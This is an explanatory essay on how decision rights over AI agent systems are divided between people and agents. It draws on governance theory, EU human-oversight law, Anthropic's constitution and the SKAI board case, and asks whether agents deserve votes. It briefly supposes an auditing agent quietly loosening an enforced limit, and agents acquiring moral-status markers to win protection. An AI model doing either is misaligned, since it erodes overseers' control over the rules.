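# Sharing the governance of AI agent systems between humans and agents: who holds which decision rights

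## What does it mean for humans and agents to share governance?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with limited human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent ecosystem is a shared environment where agents with different owners interact with each other and with people. Buildings are an early example. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes heating controllers, advisory tools and traffic-routing systems arriving "vendor by vendor", without common rules, in places where occupants, owners and operators want different things.

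Governance is the work of setting a system's rules, applying them, and changing them when they stop working. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020), a glossary of the school of institutional analysis around the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, defines it as the processes through which a group's collective decisions are "made, implemented, interpreted, and reformed". A decision right is the recognised power to take a given step in a decision. Humans and agents share governance, or have co-governance, when both hold decision rights over the rules.

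### A marketplace with ten firms

Suppose a company, the operator, runs an online marketplace for spare machine parts. Ten firms trade on it, each through an agent that buys or sells for it. A bus company's agent looks for brake discs, for example, and a foundry's agent quotes prices for them. Under one of the marketplace's common rules, no buying agent may commit more than $5,000 a day without its principal's approval. Several firms want to raise that limit to $20,000.

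The ten firms and the operator are stakeholders, meaning they have a claim to be heard on the rules. The agents' developers, public authorities and outsiders affected by the trade, such as passengers on buses with bad brakes, are plausibly stakeholders too. People disagree about whether the agents themselves are.

Only some groups of agents raise this kind of problem. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose four properties that make a population of agents a society: each agent pursues its own or its user's objective, all follow shared rules, they decide autonomously, and they interact at large scale over time. A planning agent, an executing agent and a reviewing agent that write software together lack the first property because all three serve one goal. By contrast, the bus company's agent seeks cheap brake discs whether or not that suits the foundry.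 Ten firms would be too few to meet the scale requirement, and Lee and colleagues think that no existing system yet has all four properties in full. The scale requirement matters less for governance than for their science, because ten agents with conflicting principals already need a spending rule and someone to decide it.

### The steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) explain how large corporations survive when the managers who make decisions bear little of the resulting gain or loss. They first divide a decision into four steps: initiation (generating a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (executing the chosen proposals), and monitoring (measuring how the people in charge performed and rewarding them accordingly). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so Fama and Jensen group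 these steps as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control.

Their hypothesis is that organisations whose managers do not bear the risk survive partly because they separate the management of decisions from their control. This means only that no single person has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision, so someone may still manage one decision and control another. The separation has drawbacks, and a small firm often does better without it. When one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient to let them both manage and control decisions, and the firm protects itself by making them its owners as well. When knowledge is spread across many people and hard to pass on, it is better for those who have it to propose and execute decisions while others approve and check them.

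An AI agent in the marketplace looks more like the second case. (Fama and Jensen's "agents" are human managers.) The buying agent has detailed knowledge of prices and stock, but it has no money of its own, so the bus company pays for its mistakes. Fama and Jensen's reasoning therefore favours letting AI agents propose and carry out decisions while somebody else approves and monitors them. That reasoning applies only partly, because their theory concerns private organisations that compete for survival, and the monitoring it describes works partly through rewards. It is far from clear what would count as a reward for an AI agent, or whether a reward would discipline it the way a bonus disciplines a manager.

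A rule also needs more steps than a one-off investment because it stays in force. People will disagree about what it covers, and it may eventually need to be repealed. McGinnis's definition includes interpretation and reform. Adding these to Fama and Jensen's four steps gives six: propose, approve, carry out, monitor, judge and repeal.

Each step can have a different holder. A firm might propose the higher limit, the ten firms might vote on it, the operator might enter it in the payment software, an auditing agent might watch the purchases, a human arbitrator might settle disputes, and a public authority might have the power to strike the rule down. The question of whether humans or agents govern this marketplace could then have up to six answers for a single rule.

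### Three levels of rules

The spending limit and the rule about who may change it are different kinds of rules. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, illustrate this distinction with fisheries. Operational rules govern everyday conduct, such as which fishing gear a crew may use at which spot. Collective-choice rules determine who may take part in changing the operational rules and how much agreement a change needs. Constitutional choices, at the third level, determine the collective-choice rules, as when fishers set up a marketing cooperative and settle how it will make decisions.

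In the marketplace, the limit of $5,000 a day is an operational rule. The requirement that seven of the ten firms agree to change the limit is a collective-choice rule. The rule that only firms have votes is constitutional, and changing it requires the agreement of the operator and nine firms. The level depends on the decision, regardless of who makes it. For example, the bus company acts at the operational level when its agent buys brake discs and at the collective-choice level when it votes on the limit.

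Forms of governance differ most in who holds the collective-choice rights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts them into three frames. Private owners hold the decision rights in a market frame, a regulator holds them in a state frame, and a community holds them collectively in a commons frame. The operator of the parts marketplace could have kept every decision about the limit to itself, but it moved some way towards the commons frame by giving the firms a vote. One of Elinor Ostrom's design principles for lasting commons is that most of those affected by the operational rules can take part in modifying them.

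The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, drew a related distinction between choosing rules and choosing within them. They use "constitution" to mean a set of rules that people agree on in advance and later act within. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *James M. Buchanan* compares this to setting the rules of a game and then playing it. People who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on a procedure, because they cannot foresee which side of later disputes they will be on. There is less of this uncertainty in the marketplace than in a nation, since a foundry that only sells, for example, knows quite well which spending limits it will favour next year.

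The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, turns the choice of a decision rule into a small minimisation problem. Let N be the size of the group and N_a the number of members who must agree before the group acts. A member i expects two sorts of cost. External costs, C_i, come from decisions that go against the member's interests. They fall as N_a rises and reach zero at unanimity, since nobody need consent to being harmed. Decision-making costs, D_i, are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement, and they climb steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for better terms. The rational member picks the N_a that minimises

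$$C_i(N_a) + D_i(N_a).$$

Suppose that when N_a firms must agree, decisions about spending limits give one firm an external cost of 14 × (10 − N_a) and a decision-making cost of N_a², both in thousands of dollars. The sum is 92 when six firms must agree, 91 when seven must and 92 again when eight must, so the firm prefers a threshold of seven. For a more serious matter, such as a power to seize firms' deposits, the external cost might be 18 × (10 − N_a). With the same decision-making cost, the best threshold rises to nine. Buchanan and Tullock conclude more generally that a rational person will want something close to unanimity for decisions that can alter established property rights, and will accept less for most others.

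Agents might shift this balance, since they could do much of the bargaining at low cost. If the decision-making cost in the example halves, the best threshold for the spending limit rises from seven firms to all ten. This calculation is too simple, because much of the cost near unanimity comes from members who exploit their power to block any decision, and faster negotiation does not remove that temptation.

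Entrenchment means making a rule harder to amend than ordinary rules, and it is central to how Ghoroghi applies Buchanan and Tullock to AI agents. Ghoroghi defines a constitution for a multi-agent system as an explicit, machine-readable set of higher-order rules that bind every agent in the system, regardless of who built it. In this definition, the rules also govern how people or agents make, amend and repeal lower rules. Changing the higher-order rules takes a more demanding procedure, and machinery separate from the agents enforces them. The paper is a research agenda, so the definition describes something to build. The definition also combines two of Ostrom's levels. The seven-firm threshold is a collective-choice rule in her scheme, but Ghoroghi would count it as part of the constitution if the marketplace had entrenched it.

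The word "constitution" has a third use in AI. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of written principles. As Ghoroghi points out, this shapes one model's dispositions during training. A marketplace's constitution instead limits what agents may do while they are running, whoever built them.

### One change, step by step

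The table follows the proposed increase in the spending limit through the six steps, and the last row covers changes to the procedure itself. The fourth column lists the holders in the invented marketplace, and the fifth gives one way an agent could take a larger part.

| Step | For the spending limit | Level of the decision | Holder in the example | A larger part for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
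| Propose | Put forward a rise from $5,000 to $20,000 a day | Collective choice | Any of the ten firms | Agents may table proposals in their own name |
| Approve | Accept or reject the rise | Collective choice | The ten firms, with seven votes needed | Agents vote, for their firms or for themselves |
| Carry out | Enter the new figure in the payment software | Operational | The operator | An agent updates the software after the vote |
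| Monitor | Compare each day's purchases with the limit | Operational | An auditing agent that the operator runs | The auditing agent may block a purchase |
| Judge | Decide whether two linked orders of $12,000 each broke the limit | Operational | A human arbitrator | A panel of agents rules first, with appeal to the arbitrator |
| Repeal | Withdraw the new limit | Collective choice | The ten firms, with seven votes needed | Agents may force a fresh vote on the limit |
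| Change the procedure | Alter who votes, or how many votes a change needs | Constitutional | The operator together with nine of the ten firms | Agents' consent becomes necessary for an amendment |

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It argues that real authority depends on who has the information. The fourth column records formal authority.

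### How far an agent can be involved

The fifth column mixes quite different kinds of participation. Seven of them are worth telling apart:

1. The operator consults the agents. It asks how the limit affects their trades and may ignore what it hears.
2. An agent proposes. It can put a new limit on the agenda, and the firms have to deal with it.
3. An agent casts a proxy vote. The bus company has a vote, and its agent casts it on the company's behalf.
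4. An agent casts a vote of its own, which counts in addition to its principal's.
5. An agent holds a veto and can stop a change that everyone else supports.
6. An agent judges disputes, such as the one over the two linked orders.
7. An agent takes part in amending the constitution, including the rules on what agents may do.

Being consulted gives an agent no decision right, and being able to propose gives it a right over the agenda only. An agent that casts a proxy vote is exercising a right that belongs to its human or organisational principal, so firms could still formally govern a marketplace in which agents cast all ten votes. An agent has its own say over the outcome only from the fourth item on.

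The older theory also falls short on that fourth item. Buchanan and Tullock treat human beings as the only ultimate choice-makers, and every cost in their formula falls on a person who would rather avoid it. A proxy vote fits their theory because the principal bears the costs. Giving the agent a vote of its own needs a further argument, either that the agent has something at stake or that its judgement improves the decision. It also presupposes that the agent really decides. Lee and colleagues say that when trading algorithms rigidly execute programmed strategies, the society they form is one of the firms operating them, not of the algorithms. Giving such a program its own vote would therefore give its firm a second vote.

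The numbering is a rough order and shouldn't be read as a ranking by power. An agent with a veto can keep the limit at $5,000 indefinitely but can't raise it. An agent that judges disputes has no vote but can still tighten the limit through its interpretation. If the firms meant "a day" as a calendar day and the agent reads it as any period of 24 hours, the limit becomes tighter for everyone who buys late in the evening and again the next morning.

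### Why a task is not a part in rule-making

Agents in the marketplace search, bargain and pay, and one of them audits the rest, but this does not give them a share in governing it. The difference is between "exercising a right and participating in the definition of future rights", as Schlager and Ostrom put it. The agents' position is comparable to that of the people Schlager and Ostrom call authorised users, who may enter a fishery and take fish from it but have no right to change the rules for doing so. Their example was the salmon and herring fishers of Alaska. The fishers could freely sell their permits, but the permits did not let them help write the rules. The state legislature had devised the scheme, and a commission decided how many permits there would be.

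A group can also help make some rules but not others. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, made their own rules on where crews could set their nets, but did not control who could fish there. In Newfoundland, local committees ran the lottery for cod-trap berths and only local fishers could enter it, so the community controlled access as well. A marketplace could likewise let agents help set spending limits while the firms decide which new agents to admit.

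More autonomy on the job does not move an agent across this line. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models delegation as a weight α between 0 and 1. An organisation has a recommendation from its AI system, u_AI, and one from an independently validated process, u_Ref, and it acts on the blend

$$u_{Exec} = \alpha\,u_{AI} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{Ref}.$$

At α = 0 the organisation disregards the AI system, and at α = 1 it does whatever the system recommends. Dixon's method adjusts α as evidence about the system's reliability comes in, but the organisation keeps control of the policy that sets α. The bus company could set α to 1 for all its purchases. Its agent would then decide every order but have no say over α or the marketplace's limit.

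Some cases are harder to classify, such as when the operator asks an agent to draft the new spending rule. Schlager and Ostrom's account of rights provides a test, since holding a right implies that someone else has a duty to observe it. The agent holds a right to propose if the marketplace's rules oblige the operator to put its draft to a vote. If the operator may throw the draft away unread, the agent has only done a piece of work, even though the text may be identical. The auditing agent in the table also fails this test, because the operator can replace it overnight and nobody has a duty to keep it.

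The test works well enough for formal rights but less well for what happens in practice because, as Schlager and Ostrom also observe, a law or regulation becomes a working rule only once someone enforces it. If the auditing agent lets through every purchase up to $5,400, buyers will learn to treat $5,400 as the limit, whatever the firms voted for. The agent would then have changed an operational rule without holding any decision rights.

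## Who holds the decision rights over agent systems now?

People and the organisations they run hold nearly all decision rights over agent systems. An agent that enforces a rule can bend it in practice, but the right to write or repeal the rule almost always belongs to a company, a standards body, a community of volunteers or a state. A few AI systems now have a seat on a board or an investment committee. The best-documented one with a vote is in Kazakhstan, where the financial regulator considers its appointment unlawful.

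Who can set a rule depends on how many organisations' agents it has to cover. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, base a framework on this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. The framework has three tiers, based on the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

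| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis of trust between principals | Who can act on a risk | Where the new risks come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Provenance: everyone knows whose agents these are | That organisation | Unplanned group behaviour and cascading errors |
| Federated governance | Each organisation governs its own, under shared rules | Mediation by the shared framework | The deploying organisation, and whoever runs the framework | Diverging incentives and opaque counterparties |
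| Open environments | No central authority, only voluntary standards | Verification, or no trust at all | The deploying organisation, and many parties acting together | Counterparties nobody can verify, and collective behaviour |

The parts marketplace is federated, and would be even if the operator had written every rule alone, because Reid and colleagues count both rules that participants agree among themselves and rules that a mediating party sets. The difference is large for the ten firms, which make the rules in the first case but can only accept them or leave in the second. The tiers therefore show how far an organisation's control reaches, but not who holds the collective-choice rights.

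### Where one organisation's control runs out

When one organisation owns every agent, it sets each agent's objectives and permissions, controls the networks and files they share, and oversees the system as a whole. It can also apply much of what it already does to manage staff. Reid and colleagues mention narrow permissions, audit trails, supplier checks, and having different parties start and approve a consequential action. The last of these is close to Fama and Jensen's principle. Some of these controls are weaker for agents, even inside one firm. Agents can spread an error faster than a person can step in, many copies of one agent share the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal can't deter a process that runs for only ten minutes.

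The losses grow once other organisations' agents are involved. Suppose the bus company's agent orders brake discs from the foundry's agent, and 500 of the wrong size arrive. Attribution means tracing an outcome back to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. This now requires records from both organisations, and the foundry keeps its own. Authorisation means making sure that each agent acts on a mandate from a principal. The bus company can restrict its own agent, but it can't see whether the foundry allowed its agent to substitute a different disc, or whether that agent passed the order to another agent.

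Oversight is also weaker. Responsible people should be able to see what agents are doing, understand it and intervene, but the bus company can only halt its own buying. Evaluation, which establishes whether a system is fit for its purpose, is limited in a similar way. The company can test its agent thoroughly and still learn little about how it will behave among nine others, whose owners may update them overnight.

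A federation can recover some of this through contracts, platform terms and shared infrastructure, such as identity registries, common logs and reputation systems. Whoever runs that infrastructure gains power. For example, an operator with the only complete log has a strong advantage in any dispute about what happened. In an open environment, nobody can impose a common log, so organisations have to contain and verify each interaction and hope that enough others adopt the same voluntary standards.

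Most companies still use agents in limited ways. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found mainly two kinds of agent. Some worked inside a company and produced output that a person could review or a program could verify. Others dealt with the public but had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook. Companies rarely connected agents on purpose, and where several worked in stages, often only one was active at a time. The sample was small (the acknowledgements thank ten people for advice on industry practice), and the market was changing quickly.

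Consumers can run a broad-purpose agent such as OpenClaw at home without approval from a compliance department, and these agents are starting to use companies' customer services. This does not quite fit the framework's claim that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choice, because an insurer that opened a help desk for human customers may end up dealing with strangers' agents.

### Developers, and the firms that use their models

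The developer of the model inside an agent decides how to train the model, which uses to allow and when to withdraw it. The parts marketplace has no say in these decisions, even though a new version of a model could change how half its traders bargain.

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the people who make these decisions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes its trustees as independent of management and investors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that have no economic value but carry the right to elect a growing number of the seven directors, eventually a majority. In October 2026 it had four trustees and one vacancy, left by a trustee who became an Anthropic executive.

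The trustees also advise management on major decisions, especially on AI's risks and effects on society. Neither power lets them write or remove a rule for Claude. If they disliked a rule, their strongest recourse would be to elect different directors, who could instruct management to change it. Kahn expected this serious but slow power to come under pressure from a planned stock-market listing. Anthropic was reportedly preparing shares for the listing that would give its founders extra votes, and critics objected that public shareholders would have little say over the company's direction. Firms that build agents on Claude also have no formal role in this arrangement unless they own shares.

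Anthropic has consulted Claude on its constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The constitution, published in January 2026, says that Anthropic has collected feedback on the document from Claude models. In it, Anthropic also commits to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect Claude, developing ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and working towards more formal ways of gathering its views. Anthropic says that Claude's disagreement could lead the company to change its approach.

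Anthropic has promised to consult Claude about the constitution but is not bound to adopt what it proposes. The constitution gives Claude no vote on amendments and no power to delay them. If the parties Claude serves disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say by default. This is consultation, the weakest of the seven forms of participation. Outsiders can publicly hold the company to its promise, but the constitution provides no procedure for enforcing it. The value of Claude's answers is also uncertain, because Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and concedes that Claude's endorsement is therefore not strong evidence that the text is right.

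The firm that deploys an agent controls more of its daily conduct than the developer does. The firm chooses the agent's tools and budget, decides when the agent must wait for a person's approval, and can retire it. In a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, cited by Birchall (2026) in *Bots in the boardroom*, 49% of directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions humans should keep. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, builds AI software for boards, so it has an interest in the subject.

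Many firms buy agents ready-made, and sometimes the supplier's engineers adapt them on site. Reid and colleagues note that this lets organisations without technical expertise use agents and raises new questions about supplier risk. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the buyer keeps formal authority over the agent, while some real authority moves to the supplier, who knows how the agent works. For example, a bus company that can't read its agent's configuration may approve whatever settings the supplier recommends.

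### The protocols between agents

Agents from different firms need a common technical language before they can trade. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI systems to tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let agents exchange messages and tasks. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation.

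The handover put the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board in charge of budgets and of which projects to admit, while each project still controls its own technical direction. Under MCP's governance rules at the time of the handover, anyone could propose a change to the specification. Maintainers ran parts of the project, a smaller group of core maintainers could overrule them, and the lead maintainers could veto the decisions of both. Maintainers at all three levels held their roles as individuals, not in seats belonging to their employers. A2A had a more corporate structure, with a technical steering committee whose voting members came from large technology companies, including Google.

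Neither project gives an agent a vote. Agents can help write code or draft a proposal, but a person has to accept it.

A protocol's stewards influence rules indirectly, by determining what agents can tell each other in a standard form. They can't fine a trader or expel one from a marketplace, and the protocol itself contains no spending limits. If a protocol had no standard way to state who authorised an order, the parts marketplace could still demand that information, but it would have to invent its own format and persuade ten firms to build it. Firms that dislike a decision can copy and modify either protocol, since both are open source, but leaving is hard because a protocol is useful only if the other side uses it too.

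### Public authorities

Legislators can overrule all these private arrangements, but so far they have mostly required that a human be able to intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that deploy such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

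The duty covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would fall under it, while one that buys brake discs probably would not. The duty also has a weakness when agents with different owners interact. The Act requires a responsible person for each system, but the failures that worry Reid and colleagues can arise between systems, even when each has a competent overseer with a working stop button.

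These obligations were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety legislation already regulates. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council, which had made the original rule, held the right to change the date, and companies could lobby them but had no vote.

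Singapore has relied on advisory guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued in January 2026. Reid and colleagues include it among reputable guides for organisations that run agents. The authority recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and access, choosing the points at which a human must approve an action, testing and monitoring the agent, and telling users what they remain responsible for. The authority can revise the framework at any time, and companies may depart from it without penalty, though ordinary law still applies to what their agents do.

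### Agents with a seat

Boards of directors approve what managers propose, and most of the AI systems they use only assist them. Birchall reports that Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an agent to support its board. Its directors use the agent for planning agendas and for analysis before meetings. The Abu Dhabi company IHC made a system named Aiden Insight an "AI Observer" on its board, where it follows the discussion and supplies analysis. Board observers usually attend meetings without voting.

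Waleed Al Muhairi, deputy chief executive of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $370 billion under management, told The National in Davos that the fund's investment committee has "an AI member", MAIA. It summarises proposals, checks whether valuations are plausible and makes the case against investing. Al Muhairi said it had improved discussions but does not get everything right. He did not say that it votes. Requiring the committee to hear the opposing case before it invests gives MAIA a place in the procedure, but the human members remain free to disregard what it produces.

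In September 2025, the Kazakh government elected an AI system, SKAI, to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, of which the government is the only shareholder. In *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), the fund announced SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. SKAI is built on a Kazakh language model and runs on a supercomputer inside the country. It analyses board decisions going back to 2008, along with regulations and other documents.

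SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings that the fund counts for it in 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. At a government briefing covered by the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), the fund's managing director for digitalisation explained that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI produces an opinion on each and votes accordingly. SKAI voted in favour on practically all of them, as the other members did, so this record gives no sign that it has changed an outcome.

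Even so, the board decides substantial matters. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) lists the pricing of shares, borrowing worth 1% or more of the fund's equity, and the purchase or sale of stakes of 10% or more in other entities. SKAI has one vote among eight members, and that vote binds the fund only as part of a valid board decision. Lawyers dispute whether SKAI's vote can be part of one.

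Ospanov, who writes for the Kazakh law firm Unicase, cites Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, which allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund relied on a special statute that lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov replies that this statute covers only who elects the directors, so the general law still determines who is eligible. The fund's reading would also seem to allow companies on its board, although Kazakhstan's domestic law does not let companies serve as directors.

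The financial regulator took the same view of Article 54. It told an association of minority shareholders that the requirement is mandatory for all joint-stock companies, whoever owns them. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal responsibility, as well as a legal (fiduciary) duty to act in the company's interest. The Russian news agency TASS reported the regulator's answer in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026).

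The law also forbids directors to delegate their functions, but someone has to upload SKAI's documents, and someone may have to sign its ballot when the board votes by post or electronically without convening, as it did for 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. Ospanov asks whether the person signing would in effect be voting as SKAI's delegate, and whether the ballot would count towards the quorum.

Few people could test any of this in court. According to Ospanov, a director who missed the meeting or voted against a decision may challenge it if the board broke the required procedure, and so may a shareholder whose interests the decision harms. The only shareholder is the government that put SKAI on the board, and the directors have nearly always agreed. Outside investors might have a motive to sue, but they hold shares in the fund's subsidiaries, not the fund itself, or have contracts with its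 group. Ospanov advises those who do business with the group to seek written assurances of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's part in it.

SKAI is still on Samruk-Kazyna's board, but recent documents describe its role more modestly. In 2025 the fund notified the stock exchange that SKAI had been elected as an independent director. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft Hong Kong listing document for Kazakhstan's state railway, describes it as an additional member that the government appointed "on a pilot basis". In the fund's 2025 sustainability report, *Board of Directors* does not include SKAI among the four independent members, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls it a platform used in the board's work. The pilot may also depend on who runs the fund. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reported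 a new head in December 2026, along with a presidential call for major reform.

SKAI is a weak precedent for agents that vote in their own right. The government can end its term early and the fund controls the system, so even a lawful vote would depend on the goodwill of the people whose decisions SKAI is supposed to check. Human directors can also lose their seats, but they can resign, complain publicly or go to court, and those options are part of what makes a director independent.

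Kazakhstan's restriction is common. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, also requires every director to be a natural person. British law requires at least one director to be a natural person, and obliges every director to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. Directors who fail in such duties may be personally liable. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law or vouch that it is fit to sit on a board. Whether the law could create some form of liability for agents is a separate question. The recruiter Mark Freebairn knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, and calls this "very uncommon". He named none, so it is impossible to tell whether those votes have any legal force or whether the directors agreed to consider them.

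### Wikipedia's licences for software

For about two decades, volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia have governed bots, which are programs that edit pages without a person deciding on each edit. A bot's operator, who is a human editor, files a public request describing the task, and any other editor may comment. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, a small panel of experienced editors whom the community selects, usually order a limited trial and inspect the edits before they approve or refuse the request.

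The operator has to show that the bot is useful and harmless, and that the community supports the task. The panel can judge whether a program reliably changes one date format into another, but it can't decide which format is right. If editors disagree about that, they have to settle it among themselves first. Approval covers only the task in the request, so an operator who wants the bot to do something substantially different must apply again.

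Other rights stay with the wider community. Anyone can monitor a bot through the public record of its edits, and any administrator can block it if it malfunctions. The operator remains responsible for what the bot does. Editors also hold the collective-choice rights, because they can amend the bot policy itself by consensus. The bot performs only one of the six steps in a decision, which is carrying it out.

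Something similar could work in the parts marketplace, with a panel of the ten firms licensing each new agent for stated tasks, but it would protect the firms less well than it protects Wikipedia. A bot that repairs links does much the same thing on every page, so a short trial shows reviewers most of what they need to know. A buying agent meets new counterparties and offers every day, and its developer may replace the underlying model after the panel has approved it. The firms would have to decide which changes require a new licence, and they would often learn of a change only from the developer. Wikipedia's editors have also never had to decide whether to consult a link-repairing bot, because it has no view on the policy to offer.

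## Should agents have a say of their own?

Unlike a link-repairing bot, a buying agent in the parts marketplace can easily write a page on what is wrong with its spending limit. Somebody then has to decide whether the agent's objections should affect the rules. The marketplace could give the agent a vote or only consult it. It could appoint a human trustee to look after the agents' interests when the firms make decisions. Or the law could protect agents directly, for instance by banning certain ways of treating them, and leave rule-making to people. Most arguments for giving agents a say support consultation, trustees or legal protection better than a vote.

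### Being subject to a rule, or affected by it

Political theorists have two main principles for deciding who should take part in a decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a rule binds should have a say in making it. The two can pick out different groups. A higher spending limit could get new brakes onto a bus sooner, so it affects the passengers, but it doesn't tell them to do anything. The limit does constrain the buying agents. A simple argument for including them runs as follows:

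1. Those whom rules bind or affect should help to make them.
2. Some agents have interests of their own, and rules bind or affect those agents.
3. Therefore, those agents should help to make the rules.

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make a case of this kind with an imaginary character called Emma, a whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the causal structure of a human brain). A company builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers, and her mental abilities at least match a normal adult's. She lives under legal, economic and social rules but can't vote, own property or sign a contract. She also can't develop political opinions, because the company doesn't want its product to annoy anyone. Bradley and Saad call this "wrongful disenfranchisement", one of ten wrongs that they think developers could easily commit while making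 such a system safe. They argue that it is wrong because rational agents with Emma's capacities have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them.

The story assumes the second premise, though. Emma's mind derives from human minds, and she lives in a future where scientists have strong evidence that emulations are conscious. A second character, Antony, is closer to today's agents. He is a successor of current language models, with sensors, a body and a constantly updated picture of his surroundings. Bradley and Saad argue that Antony could well have interests too, and that it would be wrong to treat him as the company treats Emma. But disenfranchisement is not among the wrongs they single out as hard to avoid with such systems, which are destruction, deception, brainwashing, confinement and stunting. The objection to disenfranchising Emma is also harder to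 extend to Antony, because having an interest in politics requires more than the ability to suffer. A dog, for example, has a strong interest in not being beaten but none in how its town is governed.

The first premise also needs a limit. Laws bind and affect children, who can't vote. Adults represent them, and the law protects them, until they can take part themselves. An agent with interests but without an adult's political judgement would therefore have a claim to a trustee and to legal protection, while only an agent like Emma would have a claim to a vote.

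It is also unclear whether the marketplace's rule binds an agent in the sense that the all-subjected principle requires. The agent can't spend more than $5,000 because the payment software stops it, much as a speed limiter holds back a lorry. The bus company has the duty to respect the limit and bears the penalty for breaking it. Someone can have a grievance against a rule only if it can thwart their will or interests, so whether the principle covers agents again depends on what kind of thing an agent is.

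### Acting on uncertain moral status

An entity has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake. Nobody has proved that any AI agent has moral status, and people who oppose giving agents a say can reasonably ask for proof first. Bradley and Saad reply that even a small probability is enough to require care. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma, the AI in their example, has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, they argue, her treatment would need a justification, since people don't let airlines expose passengers to a risk anywhere near that high. Evidence that an agent isn't conscious wouldn't rule out moral status either, because on some theories having desires or agency is enough.

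Caution of this kind is a better reason to give agents legal protection than to give them a vote. If agents turn out to feel nothing, a cheap rule against distressing them will have wasted a little money. Giving them votes reduces other voters' influence whether or not agents feel anything. If ten agents get votes alongside the ten firms, each firm's share of the vote falls from a tenth to a twentieth. If each agent has a 1% chance of having interests, the expected number of agents with anything at stake is 0.1, while all ten firms are certain to lose half their share. Weighting each agent's vote by that 1% doesn't help much. Ten agents would have a tenth of a vote between them, too little to turn six votes into the seven that a new limit needs, but 10,000 copies would have 100 votes and could easily outvote the firms.

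Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest policies including legal protection, research, bans on some kinds of system and a tax on mistreatment, but not a vote for agents. The tax would depend on how strongly a system shows the markers of moral status, multiplied by how badly its owner would be mistreating it if it had that status. They also warn that agents that don't merit legal protection might acquire the markers anyway, because protection would help them pursue their goals.

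### Human trustees

A trustee could represent agents without adding a vote for each of them. Some of this already happens inside companies, such as Anthropic, which hired an AI welfare officer in 2024. In the marketplace, a trustee might have the right to see proposed rules, object to them in writing and take the operator to arbitration. The arrangement would not grow with the number of copies of an agent, and the firms could question or replace the trustee.

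Bradley and Saad consider a welfare officer for Emma and judge the idea "very far from sufficient", though it may well be necessary. Emma is subject to many institutions besides the company that made her, and the company can't guarantee that all of them will represent her. Similarly, a trustee in the parts marketplace could object to a spending limit but would have no influence over how developers train the agents, which might matter far more to the agents.

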